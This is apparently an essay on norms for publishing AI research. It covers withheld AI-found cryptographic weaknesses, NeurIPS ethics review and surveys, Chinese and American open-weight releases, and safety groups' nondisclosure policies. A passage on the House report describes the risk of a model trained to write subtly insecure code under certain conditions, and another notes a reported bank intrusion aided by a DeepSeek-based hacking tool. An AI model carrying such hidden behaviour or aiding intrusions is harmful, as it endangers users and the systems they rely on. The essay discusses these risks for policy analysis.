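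Mallory Knodel, writing mainly about the lattice papers, defends waiting and blames much of the alarm on people who speculated before the experts had finished. Even creating a review group to give measured advice had set off rumours, because people took it as a sign that something terrible was coming.

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, thinks the secrecy has gone too far. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he writes that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. NIST, which sets America's civilian encryption standards, has not named any algorithms either. Soghoian wants more cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk, and warns that frightened organisations may rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline.

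The government may also have gone beyond asking for discretion about one result and stopped further research. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA had stopped the laboratories' AI research on cryptography, according to Soghoian, and had proposed rules for any future work that would let it see findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules might require security clearances. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency disputed these accounts two days later. Schneier expects a halt at OpenAI to help for only a few months, until open-weight models catch up, which is consistent with the lags several groups have measured.

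Another reason to doubt that the discoveries will stay secret is that the two companies made them separately, so a third group with a similar model may soon make them too. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of them.

### Whose secrets does a delay protect?

A rule of thumb from Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, helps to show what the companies can gain by waiting. Let *x* be the number of years for which some data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until attackers can break it. There is a problem if

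*x* + *y* > *z*

because somebody can record a message sent just before the switch, keep it, and read it while it still matters.

Suppose a bank needs one year to switch, and attackers would have a working method in six months if the companies published, or in 18 months if they kept it secret. A login code expires in seconds, so *x* is practically zero. If the companies published, criminals would have half a year to steal from customers, because 0 + 1 is more than 0.5. With secrecy, 0 + 1 is less than 1.5, so the bank would switch in time.

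A hospital with the same timetable must keep its records private for 30 years. The sum is 31 with or without the delay, far above both 0.5 and 1.5, so the delay does almost nothing for patients. Only a faster switch can protect them, and it can't protect anything eavesdroppers have already recorded. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years, whereas most people won't mind if somebody eventually reads their shopping history.

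On these figures, it was right to announce the problem while withholding the method, since secrecy raises *z* and the warning lowers *y*. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend. An administrator who knows which algorithm is weak can replace it first, and spy agencies can already read the guess in Valsorda's post. Officially naming the algorithms would still give attackers information, especially if Valsorda is wrong. But as that guess looks more likely to be right, withholding the names protects less, while defenders still don't know for certain which algorithm to replace first.

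### What can the four cases show?

A quiet period after withholding tells us very little, because a harmless model would also have produced one. A quiet period after release is more informative. Suppose someone in 2019 thought there was a 20% chance that GPT-2 was dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause visible harm within a year of full release half the time. If OpenAI had kept the model locked up and nothing had happened, the 20% should have stayed where it was. After a quiet year of full release, the chance falls to

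(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 11%.

These numbers are invented to illustrate a real difference. Of the four cases, GPT-2 is the only one in which the public eventually got the full model that the developer had feared to release. It therefore provides the best evidence, which suggests OpenAI was too worried about this model. But by the time of the full release in November 2019, people had heard nine months of warnings about machine-written text and had begun to build detectors, so a full release in February might have gone a little worse.

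The closest evidence for what would have happened if Mythos Preview had not been held back comes from the month after GLM-5.3's release. That month was quiet, but defenders had already had months to prepare for the release. Evo 2 provides direct evidence about whether a safeguard holds, but not about whether anyone would have misused a model without it.

These four cases are also a poor sample of withholding in general. Outsiders know about the first three because the developers announced them, and about the December findings because the NSA mentioned them and the companies then confirmed them. Outsiders can't assess a company's decision to shelve a paper if the company tells nobody, and commercial motives are probably more common in those cases.

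In the first three cases, outsiders could challenge the developer with evidence. The Brown students rebuilt GPT-2 from a published method, Black and colleagues retrained Evo 2, and Epoch AI compared Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview with other models' results. With the December findings, outsiders can study only the wording of official statements. The new safeguards on commercial models may also make it harder for independent cryptographers to look for the weaknesses.

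The companies could let people check more without revealing the method. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a full attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can see whether it recovers the secret key. So outsiders could set a puzzle using a shortened key, and the companies could publish the solution. That would reveal which algorithm is weak and roughly how weak, but not how to attack it. Green adds that subtler speed-ups are much harder to check, so this would work only if the December attacks are strong enough to solve a puzzle that ordinary methods can't.

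Researchers who held work back could publish a hash of their findings, a short fingerprint computed from a text, and release the text later to prove what they knew and when. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers briefed on the lattice work, did this with the title of the unpublished paper. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael DeBono then had two AI models suggest plausible titles until one matched the hash. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before computing the hash.

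## Should research be reviewed for harm before it is published?

Most machine learning researchers think institutions should review risky work before it is published, with 59% agreeing and 33% disagreeing in the 2019 survey. The review they supported was fairly modest, though, and existing review is even weaker. At NeurIPS, the best-documented example, ethics reviewers may not see a paper until weeks after its authors have posted it online. These reviewers cannot reject papers, and the conference has rarely rejected one on ethical grounds.

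### What did researchers agree to?

Zhang and colleagues defined pre-publication review as "a strong norm or policy" of discussing the ethics of publication when work has some chance of doing harm. The discussion had to be informed (involving the lead and senior authors), substantive (lasting at least an hour) and serious (able to lead to a real decision, such as leaving out part of the research). They then asked respondents whether companies, governments and universities should practise this, taking into account the time it would take researchers.

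| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 76 | 20% |
| Somewhat agree | 147 | 39% |
| Somewhat disagree | 72 | 19% |
| Strongly disagree | 54 | 14% |
| Don't know | 24 | 6% |

With 373 answers, the margin of error is about five points either way, so a majority clearly agreed. But the most common answer was only "somewhat agree", and the scale had no neutral option, so people without a firm view had to pick a side or say they didn't know.

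This definition doesn't require anyone from outside the project to take part. The rhino group could satisfy it by spending an hour asking what a poacher might do with each file, and then agreeing to strip the camera locations from the photographs. That would probably catch the worst problem, but everyone in the room wants the paper to be published. The 59% therefore shows support for a duty to consider harm before publishing, but is weak evidence about support for a board that could block other people's papers. Some of the 33% may have been imagining such a board, but the survey did not collect reasons.

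### Views on safety, review and sharing

Of these people, 257 rated their familiarity with AI safety research from 0 to 4 and said how the field should change the priority it gives this research, from much less (−2) to much more (2). The survey described safety research broadly, as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Zhang and colleagues tested whether either rating predicted support for review, which was also rated from −2 to 2. The table shows the results alongside the sharing results described earlier.

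| Change for each extra unit of | Support for review | Support for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI safety | +0.15 (standard error 0.05) | −0.04 (0.03) |
| Priority for AI safety | +0.26 (0.09) | +0.02 (0.04) |

Both links with review are about three standard errors from zero, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, whereas the sharing figures show no clear link. This suggests that people who care about safety want someone to decide what happens to risky papers, but don't want less openness in general. These views are compatible because the review question was about work with "some chance of adverse impacts", while the sharing question was about all research, most of which isn't dangerous.

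The contrast for familiarity, however, is less certain than the table suggests. Answers about review were about twice as spread out as the sharing scores, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The published standard errors allow a rough conversion into standard deviations, a common measure of spread. On this scale, each additional unit of familiarity goes with a rise of about 0.12 in support for review. For sharing, the 95% range runs from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.02. Familiarity might therefore reduce support for sharing as much as it increases support for review, but the survey was too small to tell.

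The contrast between support for review and support for sharing is clearer for people who want safety to have more priority. Each one-unit increase in the priority they want for safety is associated with about 0.19 standard deviations more support for review. For sharing, the range is from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.15.

Safety views also don't explain much of the support for review. Going from no familiarity with AI safety to the maximum is associated with an increase in support of only about 0.6 points on a scale four points wide. The survey can't show that learning about safety changes anyone's mind, since people who like careful procedures may be more drawn to safety research. It also defined AI safety so broadly that someone who makes image classifiers cope with blurry photographs could count as very familiar with it without ever having thought about misuse. Finally, the average sharing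 score could hide a wish to withhold trained models in particular.

### What authors wrote in 2020

The following year, NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, good and bad. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that reviewers checked whether the section was adequate, but the conference did not reject papers for that section alone. Reviewers could also flag ethical concerns, and 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets.

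Computational Complexity (2021), a blog about theoretical computer science, raised concerns about the rejections. It said the chairs might have had good reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics, but outsiders could not see which criteria they had used. The post warned of "a fine line to rejecting papers because you don't like the outcome".

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Half were no longer than 138 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Researchers in effect opted out for about 10% of papers, which the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. They did so for 25% of theory papers and 2% of applied ones, so most theorists wrote something even though they could easily have avoided it.

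The statements were somewhat more positive than negative. On average, they contained 4.6 words meaning something like "positive" and 3.6 meaning something like "negative", a measure Ashurst and colleagues call crude. Authors seem to have written more about privacy than about deliberate misuse. The word "privacy" appeared 403 times and "malicious" only 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements used "malicious".

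Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness or reliability in 21% and privacy in 19%. Some authors mentioned no negative consequences or wrote that there were none.

In a separate survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked for outside help. Ashurst and colleagues attribute much of this to incentives, because nobody held the statements to a particular standard and a frank account of serious harm could threaten the author's own interests. They also suspect that some authors confused the section with the impact statements in grant applications, which are meant to advertise benefits.

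Neither study shows that writing a statement changed what anyone released. Both examined the finished text, so they would have missed an author who thought about misuse and quietly decided to keep the weights private. Some authors who supported the requirement said that thinking about the question was the most valuable part, but they wrote their statements after finishing the research, when it was too late to change much.

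### Ethics review since 2021

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Its replacement was a checklist that asked, among other things, whether the paper discussed possible negative effects on society. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how the conference also expanded its ethics review. It recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them flagged papers, even those unlikely to be accepted, because the aim was to educate authors.

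The chairs accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and the authors met all of them. The chairs rejected one paper from the main track because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. Rejections fell from four in 2020 to one, although far more papers received an ethics review.

The table adds figures for the next two years from NeurIPS (2023). It leaves out a smaller track for datasets and benchmarks.

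| Year | Main-track submissions | Flagged for ethics review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |

The organisers took the lower rate in 2023 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It could just as well mean that reviewers had become less inclined to flag papers.

Reviewers were very inconsistent in flagging papers for ethics review in 2021. In an experiment, two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Whether a paper got an ethics review therefore depended heavily on who read it. Late in the process, the chairs ran keyword searches and found papers that reviewers had missed, including some on generating faces or voices.

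The ethics reviewers often disagreed with each other as well. When two of them examined the same paper, they split about 26% of the time. Bengio and colleagues suggest better guidance. In about 35% of cases, both said the paper had no ethical issue. Some of those papers should never have been flagged, since a few reviewers had ticked the ethics box only because a paper presented its results badly.

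The basic arrangement is still in place. In its rules for this year's conference, NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but not a separate impact section. Ethics reviewers advise, but only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says it gave authors whose papers were rejected this way detailed guidance and invited them to resubmit.

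Under the conference's code of ethics, authors should release models that carry a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct, though this would presumably not stop a fraudster. They should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, which can include code, data and weights. The code of ethics doesn't specify what to do when these two duties conflict.

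EMNLP, a conference on language processing, now publishes accepted papers with their completed responsible-research checklists attached (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). This small change might improve the answers authors give, because anyone can see a careless one. It also makes it harder for authors to neglect safeguards they promised.

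### Reviewing earlier

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*.

| For | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Disclose more in papers, and make it normal to discuss the consequences of research |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier in a project, and commend people who identify harmful ones |
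| Conferences and journals | Consider in peer review how well authors deal with consequences, and set up a separate review for risk |

NeurIPS was already trying much of what the Partnership wanted from conferences. The advice to research leaders is more useful because it addresses the two main faults of the 2020 statements. Authors wrote them too late to change the project, and had little to gain from admitting a serious risk. A doctoral student who finds a way to abuse the group's system is more likely to mention it if the supervisor welcomes such findings.

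The six recommendations are voluntary and mostly about process, so a group that follows them all still has to decide for itself whether to release the weights. Researchers may at least be willing to listen to the Partnership. In the 2019 survey, they rated their trust in it to shape AI in the public's interest at an average of 1.89 out of 3, just below "a fair amount".

Stanford University has tested reviewing AI projects much earlier, before it releases their grant money (Bernstein et al., 2021). A panel considered the ethical and social risks of 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who gave feedback said it had influenced the design of their project. They may have answered favorably because their funding depended on the panel, and the review was not mainly about publication. Even so, this is better evidence that review can change research than the NeurIPS statements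 provide.

### What experts wanted from AI companies in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked specialists what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They used AGI to mean AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, and counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the companies trying to build it. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Twenty-five respondents worked at these companies, 13 in academia and 13 in think tanks or other non-profits, with some people in more than one group.

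The survey contained 50 statements, two of which are especially relevant here.

| Companies should | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review research internally for potential harms before publishing it | 38 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that it is safe enough | 29 | 14 | 1 | 7 |

In the survey, 98% of respondents supported review before publication, and 84% opposed releasing powerful models openly without evidence of safety. Agreement on open release was about average for the survey, where the average statement got 85%, but only two of the 50 statements drew more disagreement. Respondents from the companies and from academia gave the statement on open release similar scores, though the groups were so small that only a large difference would have been detectable.

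The surveys that found 59% support for review in 2019 and 98% in 2023 asked different people different questions, so the increase does not mean that researchers changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues surveyed ordinary conference authors about every kind of institution, specified an hour-long meeting, and reminded people of the drawbacks. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, and asked only about a few powerful companies. They say their sample was probably biased towards experts they knew. They also think that the abstract wording raised agreement, since it did not specify who would run an "internal review" or what it could stop.

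Majorities in the two surveys also placed the burden of proof differently. In 2019, 53% of those asked about trained models wanted researchers to have at least a very strong reason for withholding one. In 2023, 84% wanted companies to show that release was safe. Someone could hold both views if they were thinking of the rhino classifier for the first and a system that can write computer attacks for the second. A sharing norm would then need to define which models count as powerful, which the 2023 statement did not do.

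### Does conference review come too late?

Ethics review often comes too late to stop a paper's ideas from spreading. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their own names while it considers the paper, so that the work reaches other scientists promptly. In 2026 the main ethics review ran from 6 to 20 July. If a paper posted at submission explains how to get past a bank's voice checks, criminals could have had the method for weeks by the time of the review, and rejecting the paper would not make the method secret again.

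Review can still affect the release of code, data and weights, because authors often release them later than the paper. In 2021 some ethics reviewers recommended limits on who could get a project's data or code. If a chair makes acceptance conditional on such limits, authors who want the publication have a strong reason to comply. Going through review may also make authors more careful with their next project, which was NeurIPS's educational aim.

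These replies justify keeping ethics review at conferences, but not relying on it. The discussion that Zhang and colleagues described would take place inside the institution and at the right time, before researchers post their work. A conference could support it by asking on its checklist whether authors held such a discussion before posting the preprint, and what they changed as a result.

### Do reviewers know enough about misuse?

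Far more of the 2021 NeurIPS ethics reviewers had expertise in bias than in privacy and security. Of the 105, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness, an area in which reviewers had flagged 34 papers. Only 34 had expertise in privacy and security, where reviewers had flagged 51 papers. That category also included consent, so probably even fewer knew how criminals work. If each of those 34 people took three papers, all 51 could be reviewed twice, so NeurIPS could manage the workload, but it may not have had the right specialist for each paper.

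Reviews inside an institution can be worse in this respect, because the researchers know their system better than anybody but may know nothing about poaching or bank fraud. They can fix much of this by inviting one person who does to join the review. The rhino group could consult the reserve's head of security, and the voice-cloning group could consult a bank's fraud team. A small group of reviewers is best when the details are dangerous, since every extra reader could leak them.

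Experts are far from perfect at judging the risk of misuse, as OpenAI's excessive worry about GPT-2 suggests, but non-experts can spot many mistakes. At NeurIPS in 2021, some authors had found ways to attack publicly deployed systems but hadn't properly warned the organisations concerned, and others had used datasets that the creators had withdrawn. A checklist and an attentive colleague would catch most of these problems.

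### Can companies use review to bury results?

Managers who can block a paper for being dangerous may also block one for embarrassing the company. In late 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said the paper did not meet its publication standards. Gebru left Google after the dispute. The company said she had resigned, while she said she had been fired. The paper was published in 2021. Reports that DeepMind stopped unflattering papers raise the same concern.

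Conference review can't help when a company stops a paper, because the paper never reaches the conference. Abolishing reviews for harm wouldn't help either, because an employer can block a paper without one, and employers did so long before anybody worried about the misuse of AI. It matters more whether the people who assess harm are separate from the people who protect the product, and whether anyone outside the company can see what they decided.

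Of the 37 experts who answered the question in the 2023 survey, 86% agreed that companies should publish the results of their internal risk assessments unless this would "unduly reveal proprietary information". A company could use that exception to withhold a great deal.

A company could instead publish a yearly count of its decisions. Suppose it reviewed 200 papers, delayed 12 for commercial reasons and three for fear of misuse, and stopped one. A rival or a criminal would learn nothing useful from those figures. To make the figures believable, the company would have to give authors a written reason for each decision and let them appeal to someone who doesn't work on the product.

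## How do norms differ between countries and specialities?

In late 2026 the leading Chinese developers usually let people download their best models, and the leading American developers usually don't. The two countries differ mostly on weights, since developers in both normally keep their training data private. Safety researchers disagree about whether to publish methods. Some have withheld any method that might speed up AI development, while others now want companies to publish nearly every method and withhold only the weights.

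### What Chinese and American developers release

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the release included the weights, a technical report and key parts of the training infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their flagship models only as a paid service.

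| Release | Weights | Account of methods | Code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Yes | Technical report | Some training infrastructure | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Peer-reviewed paper | For running the model | Samples |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No | Little on training | No | No |
| OpenAI's flagship models | No | Little on training | No | No |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Yes | Partial | For running the model | General description |
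| Olmo 3 (Ai2, American non-profit) | Yes | Detailed | For training too | Yes |
| Apertus (Swiss universities) | Yes | Detailed | For training too | Programs that rebuild it |

Chinese state media acknowledge that this openness has limits. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that "open source", when applied to AI models, mainly means open weights.

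There are exceptions in both countries. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, and ByteDance has sold its main models as a service. In the United States, the chipmaker Nvidia released its Nemotron 3 models with training recipes and all the data it had the right to share, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot released. Nvidia sells the chips that others need to run such models, so it has less reason than OpenAI to keep them private.

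In the 2019 survey, the few respondents with Chinese first degrees were not clearly more supportive of sharing trained models than the Americans were, so the survey doesn't explain the national difference.

### DeepSeek-R1: a published method and a private recipe

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained R1 and posted the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper that September, after eight outside experts had reviewed it, and called R1 the first major language model to go through peer review.

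The central method is simple enough to explain here. DeepSeek started from its own general model, V3, and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, mainly in mathematics and coding. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and each answer got a reward *r*, say 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

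Suppose one answer out of four is right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

DeepSeek used this method alone to train a version called R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To make R1, DeepSeek added ordinary training on about 800,000 examples and more rounds of rewards, which made the model's reasoning easier to read.

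DeepSeek described its methods for R1 in enough detail for others to use them. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had produced a similar effect in a small model playing a number game, for less than $30 of computing. Their test supports the idea behind the methods but does not confirm DeepSeek's figures for R1.

Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose more about R1. The *Nature* version gives more detail about the kinds of data used and the model's safety. It also says that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the roughly $5.6 million already spent on training V3, though news reports often quoted it as the price of the whole model. DeepSeek also responded to the accusation that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's models. It denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web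 pages used to train V3 contained some text written by AI.

The reviewers could download R1 and try it, whereas the reviewer who asked *Nature* for AlphaFold 3's code the year before never got it. But DeepSeek withheld its training code and almost all of its data. It released samples of the problems and examples used to make R1, but none of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3. Outsiders therefore can't properly check whether the training data included competition questions.

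Hugging Face started Open R1 to rebuild the missing parts of DeepSeek's R1. By May 2025 its team had assembled 350,000 reasoning examples and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which performed about as well as a model of the same size that DeepSeek had released alongside R1. The project did not rebuild R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. R1 would reach at most the lowest class on *The Model Openness Framework*'s scale, about the same as gpt-oss.

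### Who needs a fully open model?

A few developers do release everything. Ai2, a research non-profit in Seattle that makes the OLMo series of models, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its weights, training data, code and snapshots from different stages of training. Its tool OlmoTrace finds text in the training data that matches a passage the model has written, usually within seconds. A researcher who suspects that the model has memorised a test question can look for that question in the training data.

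Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their pages, including pages collected before the owners objected. This rule addresses the concern about consent that many researchers expressed in 2024, and outsiders can check whether the developers followed it because the data-preparation code is public.

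These models are much smaller than the leading Chinese ones. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, and the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. Size is not the only factor in capability, but people who want the most capable model they can download will choose a different one.

The weights are enough for the many scientists who only want to use a model. Carly (2026), in *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, points out that researchers who run a model locally don't have to send unpublished data to an AI company, which may also ease the fear of being scooped. Fernando Pérez, a Berkeley scientist quoted there, considers the biggest commercial models "complete overkill" for many tasks. A biologist can sort lab notes with Kimi K3, but a researcher studying how models learn needs more than the weights, and so needs a model like OLMo or Apertus.

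### Why do Chinese companies give their weights away?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company lost little by publishing, that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that openness earns respect and attracts talented people. Merton likewise saw recognition from peers as a reason scientists share their findings. Liang also doubted that secrecy could hold off competitors for long.

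*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists more practical motives. DeepSeek's success showed other start-ups that an open release attracts investors as well as staff. People who build on Alibaba's free models may later rent its computers. American export controls also leave Chinese companies short of chips, so they struggle to serve customers while training the next model, and releasing the weights lets customers run the model on their own chips.

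China's national policy also favours openness. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness", a phrase Webster traces to a 2017 government plan. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight distribution a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent. It cites an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and state funding that helps developers survive heavy losses.

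This is good evidence that the government now supports the practice, but it doesn't show that the government started it. The companies' own interests would be enough to explain it. A little-known company that is behind gains a lot when people adopt its model, and loses little, because customers who want the best model would have bought it elsewhere. Xinhua reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, more than any other country's.

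The same reasoning predicts that Chinese companies will become less open if they take the lead or need to make more money. There are early signs of this in some new licences, which require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Nobody has yet seen whether Chinese openness would continue after a change in the companies' interests, as a sharing norm would.

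### Pressure from Beijing

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. The consultation closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register certain transfers abroad since the day of the announcement.

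The exemption covers R1 and Kimi K3, which anyone can already download, but it can't cover unreleased models. The draft offers automatic licences for those, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media. The account also says that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have already registered and gone ahead with releases. So the government isn't stopping open releases, but it will know about them beforehand and will have a procedure it could tighten.

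The draft's technical thresholds include training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 would exceed the parameter threshold. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explains that the draft would also ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that it would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Open-weight models are getting good at both tasks, so better programming ability alone could bring a future release under the rules.

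Webster thinks a serious cyberattack on Chinese interests could turn the government against open weights. He considers a political threat less likely to do so, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach people. Analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) also expect tighter rules as Chinese models approach the frontier. By July, officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

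American export rules treat publication similarly. They generally don't apply to published technology, and when the Biden administration proposed controls on the weights of the most powerful models in January 2025, it exempted open models. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May. In both countries, publishing an artefact tends to take it outside export law, which gives companies legal as well as commercial reasons to publish.

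### Pressure from Washington

The House report came out on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation by the Republican chairmen of two committees. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions to remove.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models without having paid any Chinese developer. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one could take six months.

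The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it looks, at least for models already in use. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Alibaba can't switch those copies off or raise their price. Companies could still come to depend on the next version, which Alibaba might decide not to release.

The committees have a stronger case when they worry about hidden behaviour. A developer could train a model to write slightly insecure code in certain situations, and ordinary tests might miss it. Someone with the training data and code could look for the cause, but Chinese developers don't release those. This is an argument for fully open models, and it also applies to an American model with undisclosed data.

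In late September and early October, an attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. This counts against the view that strong open models have done no visible harm. But the attacker might have succeeded with a different model, so we can't tell from this case how much the DeepSeek model added.

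Despite these warnings, the committees don't oppose open weights. The US and Chinese governments each want other people to build on their own country's weights. The committees' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Other recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

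### Safety researchers who keep methods back

Some AI safety researchers worry more about how fast the field is moving than about what criminals might do with a model. They think a paper can do harm by helping well-meaning researchers build powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, took this furthest. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results internal unless they explicitly decided to publish them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

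Soares argued that a real advance in understanding how minds work might also show people how to build one. He added that researchers think more freely if they don't have to ask whether each idea would be safe to publish. He accepted that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit people and for outsiders to judge its work.

In late 2020 MIRI said that its private research had made too little progress, and it began looking for other approaches. Because the work was private, outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas were bad or just unfinished, and couldn't build on anything useful in them.

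Since 2024 MIRI has concentrated on public communication and policy work, which it publishes freely, but its view on sharing research has changed less than its work. In 2025 its governance team proposed an international agreement to restrict research that brings superhuman AI closer, so MIRI now wants governments to apply a version of the rule to everyone.

Anthropic's policy is narrower. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) divides the company's research into capabilities work, which makes models better at tasks in general, and safety work. Anthropic says it generally does not publish capabilities work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". One of its examples is better reinforcement learning, or training by reward. This is R1's central method, so DeepSeek published in *Nature* the kind of research that Anthropic generally withholds.

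The policy still seems to be in force, since Anthropic gave much the same reason for its cuts to METR's assessment in November 2026. But it is harder to interpret than MIRI's, because Anthropic sells some of the world's best models, and a company that cared only about money would withhold the same training methods. MIRI had nothing to sell, so secrecy brought it no obvious profit.

### Should interpretability research be public?

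Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, for example which parts recognise a lie. Anthropic publishes a lot of this research and has released some of its tools. Most safety researchers would call it safety work, but some still have doubts about publishing it.

The worry is that people who understand a network better can build a better one, and there is at least one fairly clear example. Anthropic's researchers had described a mechanism that language models use to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. In 2022 a Stanford-led team turned this into a test for new network designs, found that existing rivals to the Transformer did badly on it, and designed a new one, H3, that did well. The designers of a successor, Hyena, also drew on interpretability work.

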